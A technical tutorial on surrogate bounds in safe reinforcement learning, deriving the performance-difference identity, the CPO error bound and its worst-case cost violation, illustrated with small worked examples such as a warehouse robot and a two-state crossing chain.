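# Surrogate bounds for safe reinforcement learning in constrained Markov decision processes

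## The constrained learning problem and its terms

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, and requires the agent to keep it below a limit. The cost might count collisions in a robot task or harmful answers from a language model. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also lists driving and healthcare among the uses of safe reinforcement learning.

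An agent changes its behaviour many times while it learns, and any new version might break the cost limit before anyone has measured its cost. Surrogate-bound methods estimate the reward and cost of a new version from data that the old version collected, and bound the error in those estimates. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm based on this idea that can train neural networks. Many later algorithms start from CPO.

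### A robot with two places to be

Suppose a warehouse robot has two states, on the open floor and in a narrow aisle where people work. At each step it chooses one of two actions, "floor" or "aisle", which determines where it will be at the next step. The robot works faster in the aisle, so a step there earns a reward of 2, compared with 1 on the floor. A step in the aisle also has a cost of 1, because the robot may hit someone. The robot starts on the floor.

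This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward, a starting distribution, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the robot picks "aisle" with probability p in every state.

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect on a row of cells with a reward at one end. With γ = 0, only the last move before the goal has any value. With γ = 1, all moves are equally good because the agent can always reach the goal eventually. With γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the shortest path.

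The return J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards, and the cost return J_C(π) is the same sum for costs. With γ = 0.9, the robot's figures are

J = 10 + 9p and J_C = 9p.

At p = 0.2, the return is 11.8 and the cost return is 1.8. Some papers multiply these sums by 1 − γ, which would make the cost return 0.18.

The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards. Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and all three have cost versions. At p = 0.2 the robot's cost value is 1.8 on the floor and 2.8 in the aisle. If it chooses "aisle" from the floor, it incurs no cost now and expects 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 later, so the cost advantage of that choice is 0.72. The cost advantage of "floor" is −0.18. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, 0.2 and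 0.8, the two advantages sum to zero. This is true for any policy in any state, because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions.

One more quantity matters a great deal for what follows. The visitation distribution, d^π, is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state:

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s).

The robot spends 18% of its discounted time in the aisle at p = 0.2 and 27% at p = 0.3. Changing the policy therefore changes how often the robot must act in each state.

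### Adding the limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more costs and a limit for each. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), whose publisher, Routledge, describes its setting as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. With one cost and a limit b, the problem is

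maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b.

Policies that meet the condition are feasible, and together they form the feasible set. If the robot's limit is b = 1.8, no feasible policy can earn more than 11.8, because the robot's return is always 10 plus its cost return. Setting p = 0.2 earns exactly that. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, can earn only 10 within the limit, by staying on the floor. Alternating between floor and aisle breaks the limit, with J_C at about 4.7, and staying in the aisle breaks it by more. An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that the optimal policy in a CMDP may need randomness.

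When the states are few and the transition probabilities known, linear programming solves the problem exactly. The trick is to stop searching over policies and search over ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Both J and J_C are linear in these counts: multiply each count by its reward or cost and add up. The counts must be non-negative, and they must balance, so that visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals:

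Σ_a ρ(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′),

where μ is the starting distribution. These conditions are linear too, and *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses the resulting convexity of the set of counts in its analysis. Once a solver has found the best counts, the policy follows by division, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out: π(a|s) is ρ(s, a) divided by the total for state s. The robot needs four unknowns.

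One simulated four-legged robot in the CPO experiments has a state of 32 numbers and an action of 8. Dividing each of these 40 numbers into only ten levels gives the linear program 10^40 unknowns, and nobody knows the transition probabilities it requires. A neural network avoids the table by computing action probabilities from the state with a few thousand weights. But each weight affects the policy in many states at once, and J_C is not a linear function of the weights, so the problem is no longer a linear program. The remaining option is local search, which moves from the current policy π_k to the best feasible policy close to it.

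### Judging a policy before it runs

Local search requires knowing which nearby policies are feasible. The obvious way to find J_C for a candidate is to run it and add up the costs, but a safety limit should prevent bad candidates from being run.

Estimating one policy's return from another policy's data is called off-policy evaluation, and Achiam and colleagues cite its difficulty as their reason for taking a different approach. The textbook technique is importance sampling, which weights each recorded run by how much more likely the new policy was to produce it than the old one. The weight is the product of π′(a|s)/π(a|s) over all steps. Suppose the warehouse robot's data come from p = 0.2 and the new policy has p = 0.3. Each "aisle" choice contributes a factor of 1.5 and each "floor" choice 0.875. After 50 steps the weights are so uneven that, by a common rule of thumb, a thousand runs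 provide about as much information as fifty. After 100 steps they provide about as much as two. Murphy describes a version that weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, which helps but still multiplies one factor per step.

A surrogate uses the new policy's actions but replaces its state visitation distribution with the old policy's. This introduces an error that must be bounded theoretically.

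### The Lagrangian alternative

Most safe reinforcement learning methods do something else, according to Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*. They charge the agent for cost. A Lagrangian, or primal-dual, method puts a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost and trains the policy to maximise

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − b).

The price λ is the multiplier. After each round the method adjusts it by the excess over the limit:

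λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + α (J_C(π_k) − b)),

where α is a step size. The update needs the cost return of a policy that has already run, which is easy to measure. That is the method's great convenience and also its weakness, since the violation comes first and the price rises afterwards. *CSPO* (2026) accordingly describes the constraint as enforced only indirectly, through the growth of λ. Achiam and colleagues point out that the method guarantees feasibility only for the policy at convergence, and not for the ones along the way.

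The warehouse robot shows how badly this can fail. Each step in the aisle adds 1 to the reward and 1 to the cost, so the best policy always takes the aisle when λ is below 1, giving J_C = 9, and never takes it when λ is above 1. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of λ = 0.9, the robot takes the aisle for one round and λ rises to 1.62. It then avoids the aisle for four rounds while λ falls through 1.44, 1.26 and 1.08 to 0.9, and the cycle repeats. The average cost return over the five policies is 9/5 = 1.8, exactly the limit, but each policy's own return is either 9 or 0. Setting λ to its correct value of 1 would not help, because every policy would then score 11.8 and maximizing the score would not favor the feasible ones.

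Practical algorithms move the policy in small steps rather than straight to the best response, so it oscillates less, but the same mechanism still operates. Liu and colleagues describe how the multiplier falls once the policy becomes feasible, reward dominates the update again, and the policy drifts back over the limit. Noise is not the cause, since Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a fixed policy the multiplier that exactly minimises the Lagrangian jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost return crosses b, even with perfect cost estimates. The policy can also change faster than the multiplier adjusts, as in the CPO experiments, where a quadruped's cost spiked when it learned to run under a Lagrangian method.

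Two changes damp the oscillation. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, add a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic term in λ, and prove that, in finite problems, the policies themselves then approach the optimum. The proof does not cover neural networks. The standard scheme guarantees convergence to the optimum only for a random mixture of all the policies so far. Yu and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth response that can start penalizing cost while the policy is still feasible. Neither change certifies a candidate policy as feasible before it runs.

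### Four meanings of "safe during training"

Authors use the phrase for at least four different things, and a method can deliver one of them while failing another.

One meaning of safety is that every policy is feasible in expectation, that is, J_C(π_k) ≤ b for every k. The robot that keeps p = 0.2 throughout meets this condition, but the Lagrangian cycle violates it at every fifth policy.

A weaker demand is small cost regret, which Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, define as the total excess over the course of training. For one cost and K policies, in unnormalised returns, it is

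Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} max(0, J_C(π_k) − b).

The Lagrangian cycle adds 7.2 to this sum every five policies. Without the "max", the four policies under the cost limit would cancel the one over it and the cycle's regret would be zero, even though later caution does not undo earlier harm. Müller and colleagues use this cancellation to explain why earlier guarantees for primal-dual methods were compatible with unsafe training. Even with the "max", a typical theorem shows only that cost regret grows more slowly than K. The average excess then shrinks towards zero, but an individual policy may still far exceed the limit.

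Other authors want only a small fraction of runs to be unsafe, that is, to contain a bad event. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) treats the number of unsafe runs allowed in training as a budget. Feasibility in expectation does not guarantee few unsafe runs. At p = 0.2 the warehouse robot is feasible, yet 89% of its runs enter the aisle within the first ten moves. A tight enough cost limit can guarantee it, because the chance of at least one unsafe visit never exceeds the expected number of visits. If the undiscounted expected number is at most 0.01, at most one run in a hundred is unsafe. Wachi and colleagues class this as a conservative approximation, since a run with ten unsafe visits counts ten times. The two conditions coincide when a run can incur the cost only once and there is no discounting, but they are not equivalent in general, as *Towards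 Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states.

The strictest meaning of safety is that the agent never enters an unsafe state, during training or afterwards. Wachi and colleagues write this as a limit on the cost of every step that must hold with probability 1, and give planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications. The warehouse robot could meet this limit only by staying on the floor, which gives a return of 10.

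The basic theory of surrogate bounds concerns feasibility in expectation. It bounds the next policy's cost return, which is an average over runs, but not how much individual runs vary around that average.

### How far apart two policies are

A surrogate's error depends on how much the policy has changed, so bounding it requires a measure of distance between policies. The total variation between two policies in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If the robot's policy changes from p = 0.2 to p = 0.3, the total variation is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

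Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio under the new policy:

0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ 0.028.

The KL divergence is not symmetric; with the two policies exchanged, it is about 0.026. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In this example, that bound is 0.119 and the true value is 0.1. Theorems usually start from total variation, but the inequality lets them apply to algorithms that control KL divergence, as most do.

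A trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over the current policy's visitation distribution, is at most δ. With δ = 0.01 and the same p in both states, the robot can change p from 0.2 to any value between about 0.146 and 0.258. Because δ limits only the average divergence, a new policy can differ more in states that the current policy seldom visits. If the robot changes its behaviour only in the aisle, where it spends 18% of its discounted time, it can raise its probability of staying there from 0.2 to about 0.34.

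A policy close to a feasible one can also be infeasible. A single step that the trust region allows can take the robot to p = 0.258, where its cost return is about 2.3, half a unit over the limit.

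## Deriving the surrogate and its error bound

Before the warehouse robot tries p = 0.258, an algorithm has to predict the cost return from data collected at p = 0.2. The surrogate makes this prediction using the old policy's visitation distribution. For this robot the prediction happens to be exact, because the new policy has the same average cost advantage, about 0.052, on the floor and in the aisle, so the time spent in each doesn't matter. Surrogates are inaccurate when that advantage differs between states, and showing this requires a slightly different example.

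### The crossing example

An agent starts in state 0. At each step there it either stays or crosses to state 1, with probability p of crossing. In state 1 it is careless with probability q, at a cost of 1, and then returns to state 0 whether it was careless or not. The cost return is

J_C = γpq / ((1 − γ)(1 + γp)).

With γ = 0.9 and p = q = 0.1, the cost return is 0.0826. If the agent raises both probabilities to 0.2, the cost return becomes 0.3051, an increase of about 0.223. The task is to predict that increase, or at least bound it from above, using only data from the old policy.

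### The exact change

An exact formula for the difference between two policies' returns does exist. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what is now called the performance-difference identity:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d^π′(s) Ā(s), where Ā(s) = Σ_a π′(a|s) A(s, a).

Here A is the old policy's advantage function, and Ā(s) is the average of A over the actions that the new policy takes in state s. Kakade and Langford multiply returns by 1 − γ, but the formula has the same form without this factor because it scales both sides equally.

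The proof is short, and Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give a clean version. The advantage A(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of

r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

We run the new policy, multiply the advantage at step t by γ^t, and sum over all steps. The term γV(s_1) from step 0 cancels −γV(s_1) from step 1, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving the discounted sum of rewards minus V(s_0). The average of this quantity over runs is J(π′) − J(π). Grouping the sum by state instead of by time gives the visitation distribution and the factor 1/(1 − γ).

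The argument doesn't depend on r being a reward, so the identity also holds for costs. In state 1 of the crossing example, a careless act costs 1 more than a careful one and leads to the same place, so raising q by 0.1 gives Ā(1) = 0.1. In state 0, crossing is worse than staying by γ(V(1) − V(0)) = 0.0826, so raising p by 0.1 gives Ā(0) = 0.0083. The new policy spends 84.7% of its discounted time in state 0 and 15.3% in state 1, so the increase in cost is 10 × (0.847 × 0.0083 + 0.153 × 0.1) = 0.223, as found above.

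If Ā(s) is at least zero in every state, the new policy's return cannot be lower than the old one's, whatever the state distribution d^π′. Schulman and colleagues point out that this rarely helps in practice, because with estimated values Ā will almost always be negative in some states. The effect of the update then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, and finding that out means running it.

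### Keeping the old policy's states

The surrogate replaces d^π′ with d^π:

L(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d^π(s) Ā(s).

The algorithm can estimate every part of this from the old policy's data. The recorded states already follow d^π, so it only weights each recorded advantage by π′(a|s)/π(a|s) to account for the new policy's actions. Each sample needs one ratio rather than a product of ratios over a whole run.

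The table compares the surrogate with the truth in the crossing example. Totals are computed before rounding.

| | State 0 | State 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost advantage of the new policy | 0.008 | 0.100 | |
| Old share of discounted time | 0.917 | 0.083 | 1 |
| New share of discounted time | 0.847 | 0.153 | 1 |
| Cost increase in the surrogate | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.158 |
| True cost increase | 0.070 | 0.153 | 0.223 |

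The surrogate predicts an increase of 0.158, which is about 29% too low. Almost all of the error comes from state 1. The surrogate includes the extra carelessness there, but only at the old rate of visits. Under the new policy the agent is in state 1 nearly twice as often, and it is more careless on those extra visits too. The surrogate slightly overstates the contribution of state 0, where the agent now spends less time, but this offsets very little of the underestimate.

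Schulman and colleagues explain this by supposing that both policies run with the same random numbers, so that they usually choose the same action. The surrogate accounts for the first time they disagree, but not for later disagreements in the same run. In the crossing example, an extra crossing followed by an extra careless act is two disagreements, so the surrogate leaves out that combination.

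For small changes the omission hardly matters. Subtracting the surrogate from the identity gives its error exactly:

J(π′) − L(π′) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s (d^π′(s) − d^π(s)) Ā(s).

When π′ = π, the difference in visitation is zero and so is Ā(s), because a policy's advantages over itself average to zero. If the policy changes by a small amount h, each factor is roughly proportional to h, so their product is roughly proportional to h². The surrogate therefore has the same value and gradient as the true return at the current policy. Kakade and Langford showed this for policies that mix an old policy with a new one, and Schulman and colleagues state it for any policy that depends smoothly on its parameters. If p and q rise by only 0.01 each, the true increase is 0.01652 and the surrogate's is 0.01583. Making the step ten times smaller makes the error about 93 times smaller.

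A small enough step that improves the surrogate must therefore also improve the true return. The gradient does not determine how small the step must be, so a safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the surrogate's error for a step of a given size.

### Bounding the error

The exact error contains d^π′, which is unknown, so the proof replaces it with a quantity that can be estimated from the old data. The version below specialises the proof by Achiam and colleagues to the old policy's value function.

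**Separate the two factors.** Hölder's inequality, in the form needed here, says that a sum of products is at most the sum of the absolute values of one factor times the largest absolute value of the other. Applied to the exact error, it gives

|J(π′) − L(π′)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · Σ_s |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)|, where ε = max_s |Ā(s)|.

In the crossing example, ε is 0.1. Each state's share of discounted time changes by 0.070, so the changes sum to 0.140 and the bound on the error is also 0.140. The true error is 0.064. Achiam and colleagues suggest that other forms of Hölder's inequality might lead to different and useful bounds.

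**Bound the change in visitation.** Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the agent follows π, and let μ be the starting distribution. The visitation distribution satisfies a balance condition like the one in the linear program:

d^π = (1 − γ)μ + γP_π d^π.

Writing the same equation for π′ and subtracting gives

d^π′ − d^π = γP_π′(d^π′ − d^π) + γ(P_π′ − P_π)d^π.

The last term is the new shift, which arises because the new policy sends the agent to different places from the states that the old policy visits. The term before it carries the existing shift forward by one step. Substituting the equation into itself again and again yields

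d^π′ − d^π = γ · Σ_t (γP_π′)^t (P_π′ − P_π)d^π.

Two facts complete this part of the proof. Moving probability around with P_π′ can never increase the total size of a shift, so the sum over t multiplies the new shift by at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). And the new shift from a state s is at most Σ_a |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|, which is twice the total variation between the policies in that state. Together they give

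Σ_s |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[TV(s)],

where TV(s) is the total variation in state s and the expectation is over the old policy's visitation distribution, s ~ d^π. This detail is what makes the result usable. Total variation is easy to compute in any recorded state, and the recorded states are already a sample from d^π.

The crossing example shows how much this step can loosen the bound. The total variation is 0.1 in both states, so the right-hand side is 1.8, while the left-hand side is 0.140. The shares of time under any two policies can differ by at most 2 in total, so a limit of 1.8 rules out very little. Most of the gap comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ) = 10, which allows for every shift to persist through the whole discounted future. In this example, the agent leaves state 1 after a single step, and its shifts die out almost at once.

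**Put the pieces together.** Inserting the second inequality into the first gives the error term:

2γε/(1 − γ)² · E[TV(s)].

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up advantages over time and the other from letting shifts in visitation persist. For reward, where the danger is that the surrogate is too optimistic, the bound is

J(π′) ≥ J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[Ā(s)] − 2γε/(1 − γ)² · E[TV(s)].

For cost the danger runs the other way, and the error term is added:

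J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[Ā_C(s)] + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · E[TV(s)].

The subscripts mark the same quantities computed from costs, and all expectations are over d^π. The proof requires no assumptions about the form of the policy, so it holds whether the policy is a table of probabilities or a neural network.

In the crossing example, the error term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1/0.01 × 0.1 = 1.8, so the theorem bounds the increase in cost by 0.158 + 1.8 = 1.958. The bound holds, but it is nearly nine times the true increase of 0.223.

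For example, suppose the cost limit is b = 0.5 and the agent raises p and q together. The true cost return stays within the limit until both reach about 0.262, but the surrogate bound can certify policies only up to about 0.144. Policies between these values are feasible, but an algorithm that requires certification would reject them.

### From total variation to KL divergence

Pinsker's inequality brings in the KL divergence one state at a time: TV(s) ≤ √(KL(s)/2). The theorem needs an average over states, however, and a trust region limits the average KL divergence, not the average of its square root. Jensen's inequality closes this gap. Because the square root curves downwards, the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. So

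E[TV(s)] ≤ E[√(KL(s)/2)] ≤ √(E[KL(s)]/2),

and the last expression can replace E[TV(s)] in either bound.

Converting from total variation to KL divergence loosens the bound. In the crossing example, the KL divergence is 0.0444 in each state. The square root of half the divergence is 0.149, compared with a total variation of 0.1, so the error term rises from 1.8 to 2.68. All of this increase comes from Pinsker's inequality. Jensen's inequality adds nothing here because the divergence is the same in both states, but it loosens the bound more as the policy change becomes more uneven across states.

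The error term shrinks with the square of the step size, as the surrogate's true error does. Its square root shrinks only in proportion to the step, but ε also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. The old policy's advantages average to zero under the old policy, so Ā(s) can be written as Σ_a (π′(a|s) − π(a|s))A(s, a), which is at most 2 TV(s) · max_a |A(s, a)|. Reducing the step from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore reduces the error term from 1.8 to 0.018.

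### Other choices of value function

Achiam and colleagues prove a more general version of this theorem, in which any function f of the state can replace the old policy's value function V. The advantage is then replaced by r + γf(s′) − f(s), where s′ is the next state. This is useful because real algorithms have only a network trained to approximate V. The bound still holds when f is that network, but with a different ε.

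If f is the new policy's own value function, the error term ε is zero and the surrogate is exact. No algorithm can use this choice, because the surrogate is meant to avoid computing a value function for every candidate policy. But it shows that the error comes from evaluating the new policy's actions with outdated values. If the values hardly change from one policy to the next, the surrogate is nearly exact, even if the agent behaves very differently.

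### How the bound developed

The identity and the idea of penalising policy change both existed in 2002, but the bound took another fifteen years to reach this form. Most of the later work went into finding a better measure of that change.

Kakade and Langford wanted a guarantee for approximate policy iteration, which estimates the value of each action and then switches to the actions that look best. If the estimated state values are wrong by up to e, a full switch can make the policy worse, by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ). Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, goes only part of the way. It mixes the old policy with a target policy and gives the target a weight α:

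π_new = (1 − α)π + απ_target.

With probability (1 − α)^t, the mixture has not yet used the target policy by step t, in which case the agent's state has exactly the distribution it would have had under the old policy. In the remaining cases the error at that step is at most 2αε, where ε is now the largest average advantage of the target policy. Summing over time gives an error term of

2γεα² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))).

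The guarantee is sound, but the algorithm is slow because the step size that Kakade and Langford derive from the guarantee never exceeds (1 − γ)/4. At γ = 0.9, the policy moves at most 2.5% of the way to its target in one update. The guarantee also covers only mixture policies, which Schulman and colleagues call unwieldy and restrictive in practice. A mixture has to keep every target policy it has used, which with neural networks means storing one network per update.

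In *Safe Policy Iteration*, Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013) instead chose each new policy by maximising a lower bound on its improvement. They tested two such algorithms on small chain-shaped problems and on Blackjack. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper of the same name, describe the 2013 bound as depending on the distance between the old and new policies in the state where they differ most. Measuring this distance directly, rather than using a mixing weight, lets the algorithm take a longer step towards a target policy that already resembles the current one, because the penalty is smaller. The 2013 bound also replaced ε with half the spread of Ā across states, which is never larger than ε. According to Metelli and colleagues, Pinsker's inequality entered this line of work in another 2013 paper by Pirotta and coauthors, on parameterised policies.

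Schulman and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks. Their algorithm, TRPO, came with a theorem for any pair of stochastic policies, with the error term

4γ · max|A| · (max_s TV(s))² / (1 − γ)²,

where max|A| is the largest advantage of any single action in any state. The proof uses the shared random numbers described earlier. If the policies differ by at most α in every state, one can couple them so that they disagree at each step with probability at most α, and an error requires at least two disagreements, which is where the square comes from. The paper then replaces the squared total variation with the KL divergence through TV² ≤ KL, a weaker inequality than Pinsker's by a factor of two.

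The theorem behind TRPO penalises the largest divergence in any state, which cannot be measured from samples when the agent has visited only a small fraction of the states. Enforcing a limit on it would also require one constraint per state. TRPO instead limits the average divergence over visited states, which Schulman and colleagues call a heuristic. In their experiments, this performed about as well as limiting the maximum, but the theorem did not explain why.

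Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, supplied the missing theory with a surprisingly small change to the mathematics. An appendix to the TRPO paper already contains nearly the same expansion of the change in visitation, but it bounds the matrix P_π′ − P_π by itself, so the result depends on the worst state. Achiam applies the matrix to d^π before taking the bound, which weights each state by how often the old policy visits it. The note presents this visitation inequality as new and uses Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities to give TRPO its first worst-case guarantee with an average divergence. It considers only reward and has no experiments.

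The 2017 CPO paper added the upper bound and applied it to costs. Its acknowledgements credit Peter Chen with independently deriving an equivalent improvement bound at about the same time. Metelli and colleagues later strengthened the 2013 result in the same way, replacing the worst-state distance with an average while keeping the half-spread. Their version also allows a third policy to collect the data.

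Averaging helps most when an update changes behaviour in states that the agent rarely visits. Suppose the agent in the crossing example raises q from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves p unchanged. It still visits each state as often as before, so the surrogate is exact. The table gives the error term from each stage of the history for this update and the original one. The results before 2017 concern reward, and the table applies them to cost by treating cost as negative reward.

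| Year and measure of change | p and q both rise | Only q rises |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, mixing weight | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2013, worst-state total variation | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 2015, worst-state total variation, squared | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 2015, worst-state KL divergence | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 2016–17, average total variation | 1.80 | 0.15 |
| 2016–17, average KL divergence | 2.68 | 0.77 |
| True error of the surrogate | 0.06 | 0 |

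When only q rises, the average total variation is 0.008, because the old policy spends just 8.3% of its time in state 1. CPO's error term falls to 0.15, while the worst-state versions change little or not at all. When both probabilities rise, the change is equally large in every state, so averaging does not reduce the error term, and the 2002 and 2013 error terms are smaller than CPO's. Achiam and colleagues describe their result as tightening the earlier bounds. This is always true of the 2015 theorem, which can be recovered exactly from CPO's bound by replacing the average with the maximum and ε with 2 max_s TV(s) · max|A|, but it is not always true of the 2002 and 2013 bounds.

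There is still no way to use the older results at scale. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no version of conservative or safe policy iteration keeps its guarantee at every step when the value function is approximated. The average-divergence bound suits neural networks much better, but it still contains one worst-case quantity, the coefficient ε. This is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never seen, and estimating it is the hard part, according to Achiam's note. If a guess at ε is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, but a value that is provably high enough may be far too high. In the crossing example, someone who knew only that costs lie between 0 and 1 and that the policies differ by 0.1 in each state could prove that ε is at most 1. The error term would then be 18, although no policy can have a cost return above 10 with these costs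 and γ = 0.9.

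## Calculating the worst-case violation of one update

An algorithm can use the surrogate bound in two ways. It can require the whole bound, including the error term, to stay within the cost limit, so that every policy it accepts is feasible. Or it can require only the surrogate to stay within the limit and use the error term to calculate how far the true cost return might exceed that limit. Achiam and colleagues derive both updates. They call the second one CPO, and it does not guarantee feasibility.

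### Keeping the error term in the constraint

Let D be the average KL divergence of a new policy from the current policy π_k. The update that keeps the error term, called the certified update below, is

maximise E[Ā(s)] − α√D subject to J_C(π_k) + E[Ā_C(s)]/(1 − γ) + β√D ≤ b.

The coefficients α and β come from the error terms in the surrogate bounds. The cost error term, 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · √(D/2), equals β√D when β = √2·γε_C/(1 − γ)². For reward, α = √2·γε/(1 − γ), which has one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the objective leaves it out.

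The left side of the constraint is an upper bound on the new policy's cost return, so any policy that satisfies the constraint is feasible. If π_k is feasible, it satisfies the constraint itself, because D and the average advantages are zero when the policy doesn't change, which leaves J_C(π_k) ≤ b. So if the first policy is feasible, every later policy is too. The return can't fall either, because keeping π_k gives an objective value of zero and the chosen policy must do at least as well.

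All this depends on the coefficients, which the CPO paper describes only as "appropriate". They are hard to set because ε is the new policy's largest average advantage in any state, which is unknown until the algorithm has chosen that policy. A constant large enough for every possible policy would avoid this problem, but for any γ above 0.5, the best choice is then to keep the current policy. The smallest such constant is max|A|, the largest advantage of any single action, because a policy could take that action every time. Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities limit E[Ā(s)] to √2·max|A|·√D, and the penalty is γ/(1 − γ) times that limit. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is nine times the greatest possible gain.

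The algorithm must therefore use a separate ε for each candidate. The penalty then shrinks with the square of the step, so an update can be worthwhile, but only if it is very small. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the constraint limits D to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ even when the current policy is a full unit below the cost limit and the surrogate predicts no change in cost. Achiam and colleagues abandoned the certified update because they expected steps this small when γ is close to 1.

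### CPO's update

CPO removes both penalties and limits D directly:

maximise E[Ā(s)] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[Ā_C(s)]/(1 − γ) ≤ b and D ≤ δ.

The surrogate must now meet the limit, but the true cost return may not. The surrogate bound gives the largest possible excess:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ J_C(π_k) + E[Ā_C(s)]/(1 − γ) + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · √(D/2).

The first two terms on the right are the surrogate, which is at most b. In the last term, D is at most δ, and 2√(δ/2) = √(2δ). So

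J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)².

This is Proposition 2 of the CPO paper, and the term added to b is the worst-case violation.

Proposition 1 is the equivalent for reward and shows that one update can lower the return by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)². Its proof also uses the fact that keeping the current policy would give an average advantage of zero, so the chosen policy must have an average advantage of at least zero. Achiam and colleagues state that CPO inherits this result because it is a trust-region method, but this step holds only if the current policy satisfies the cost constraint. From an infeasible policy, CPO may have to accept a lower surrogate return to bring the cost down, and Proposition 1 then no longer applies. Proposition 2 doesn't require a feasible starting policy.

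In the crossing example, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the agent can raise p and q together from 0.1 to about 0.145. If the cost limit b is 0.154, the surrogate for the new policy is just under the limit, so CPO accepts the policy. Its true cost return is 0.167, which exceeds the limit by 0.013. With ε_C = 0.045, the theorem's bound on this excess is 0.57.

Leaving out the error term is still normal practice. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents that must withstand disturbances, also limits the change in policy separately. It calls this standard for trust-region methods and derives the resulting worst-case violation.

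### The size of the guarantee

The table evaluates Proposition 2 for three discount factors, assuming that the cost of each step is between 0 and 1. No policy can then have a cost return above 1/(1 − γ), so a worst-case violation larger than that gives no information.

| γ | Worst-case violation at δ = 0.01 | Largest possible cost return | ε_C above which the theorem is uninformative | δ that limits the violation to 1 when ε_C = 0.1 |
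|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.7 ε_C | 10 | 0.79 | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.99 | 1,400 ε_C | 100 | 0.071 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.999 | 141,000 ε_C | 1,000 | 0.0071 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The middle row uses realistic settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) ran CPO with these values as a baseline for its own algorithm. If the limit is zero, the theorem is uninformative once ε_C exceeds 0.071, and this threshold falls as the limit rises. An ε_C of 0.071 is not large, since the new policy reaches it if, in a single state, its actions raise the chance of one immediate costly step by about 7 percentage points and change nothing else.

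The worst-case violation falls slowly as δ shrinks, because it depends on the square root of δ. To limit the violation to 1 when ε_C is 0.1, δ must fall from 0.01 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 20,000 times smaller. With a trust region of that size, the agent in the crossing example could raise p and q from 0.1 only to about 0.1003. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the bound in its own extension of Proposition 2 loosens as the discount factor γ approaches 1 unless δ also shrinks. For a fixed ε_C, δ has to shrink roughly in proportion to (1 − γ)⁴ to keep the bound from loosening.

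This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because ε_C also falls if the policy changes less in every state. If ε_C were 0.1 at δ = 0.01 and shrank in proportion to the step, a δ of about 7 × 10⁻⁵ would be enough. But a smaller trust region does not guarantee that the policy changes less in every state.

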